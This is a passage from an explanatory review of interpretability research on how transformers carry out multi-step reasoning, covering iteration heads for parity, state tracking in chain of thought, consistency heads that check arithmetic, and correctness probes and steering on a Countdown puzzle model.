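The head in the second layer attends to position 3 and retrieves the digit there, a 1. The second MLP layer combines it with the previous state, also 1, and gets 0. Cabannes and colleagues call this pair of attention steps an iteration head.

The researchers derived the circuit on paper before finding it in trained models, so they had a specific algorithm to test. Accuracy fell to nearly chance when they blocked either of the circuit's two attention steps, but stayed perfect when they blocked every attention route outside the circuit. They also retrained only the second MLP layer of a model that had learned to copy its input, and the model reached 100% accuracy on parity in fewer than 20 passes through the data. The attention steps find the right digit whatever the task, and that MLP layer holds most of the task's rule.

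This is a much more complete explanation than anyone has for a large model, but other circuits are possible. Models with smaller activations sometimes learned a different way to find the digit, and a one-layer model, which can't contain an iteration head, also learned to write correct parity chains.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, extended this kind of analysis to harder tasks with 60 possible states. In a model similar to GPT-2, they found groups of neurons in the late MLP layers that correspond to individual states. When they replaced the latest written state with a wrong one, accuracy on the next state fell to 1.7%, while errors further back made almost no difference, so the model was using the written chain to compute the next state. The algorithm did not extend far beyond its training. Accuracy was 99% on sequences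 of 20 steps, the longest in its training, but fell to 53% on 23 steps and zero on 30.

### Whether narrow findings carry over

Cabannes and colleagues argue that large models probably develop similar circuits, because their training text contains many kinds of multi-step reasoning with the same underlying structure. They have some evidence that skills transfer between tasks. A model first trained on an easier iterative task learned parity in under 300 passes through the data in total, while a model trained from scratch needed about 1,000.

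A mechanism found on one narrow task can have wider uses in a large model. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes a sentence of a required length, a task unrelated to the Countdown puzzle. They found three heads that track how many words remain. The same heads are active when the model predicts the end of a tweet or formats a table. Their internal geometry also matches what Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a line-breaking task. But Dunefsky and colleagues started with a large general model, whereas Lee and colleagues started with one trained on a single puzzle, and that training may itself have created the simplicity that made their study possible. The jump from 3 heads to 351 in the 14-billion-parameter model suggests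 that it did.

General-purpose models contain attention heads that compare numbers. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and found "consistency heads", which help a model reject "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", where the numbers disagree. If the sum is also wrongly given as 16, the models usually accept the mistake. Qwen2.5-1.5B could do the sum itself, but when given pairs of prompts, one with this repeated error and one without, it judged both correctly only 12% of the time. Replacing the activity of six consistency heads with their activity on an error it could detect made the model reject many more of the repeated errors.

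The correct sum becomes readable only in the model's higher layers, after the comparison. Feeding an activation from layer 22 back into layer 1 raised accuracy by about 81 percentage points. The Countdown model's check has the same weakness, because it compares the written result with the target and misses errors in the arithmetic. So the ability to compare a number with one already in the text seems most likely to carry over to other models. This would help a model check a solution by substituting it into an equation, but not judge whether a step in a proof follows.

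Lee and colleagues acknowledge that most problems don't state the answer in the prompt, so checking would have to draw on the model's general knowledge. They speculate that this kind of checking would use similar directions. Large models can also avoid the intended computation. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that link the subject of a question directly to the answer, or treat subtraction as if order didn't matter. A small model whose training rules out such shortcuts may learn a cleaner algorithm than a large model uses.

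Even within Countdown, researchers can predict whether a model's answer will be correct without being able to reliably improve it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on a harder version with six numbers and explicit backtracking. By the end of the trace, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.94. But steering the model along directions for correctness didn't reliably improve its answers. In one of the best results, on 256 puzzles, steering corrected five wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong.

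That failure is less surprising given the steering examples from Lee and colleagues, where pushing the model towards "solved" made it mark 52 as correct when the target was 46. A direction can represent that an answer is right without encoding which numbers to combine.
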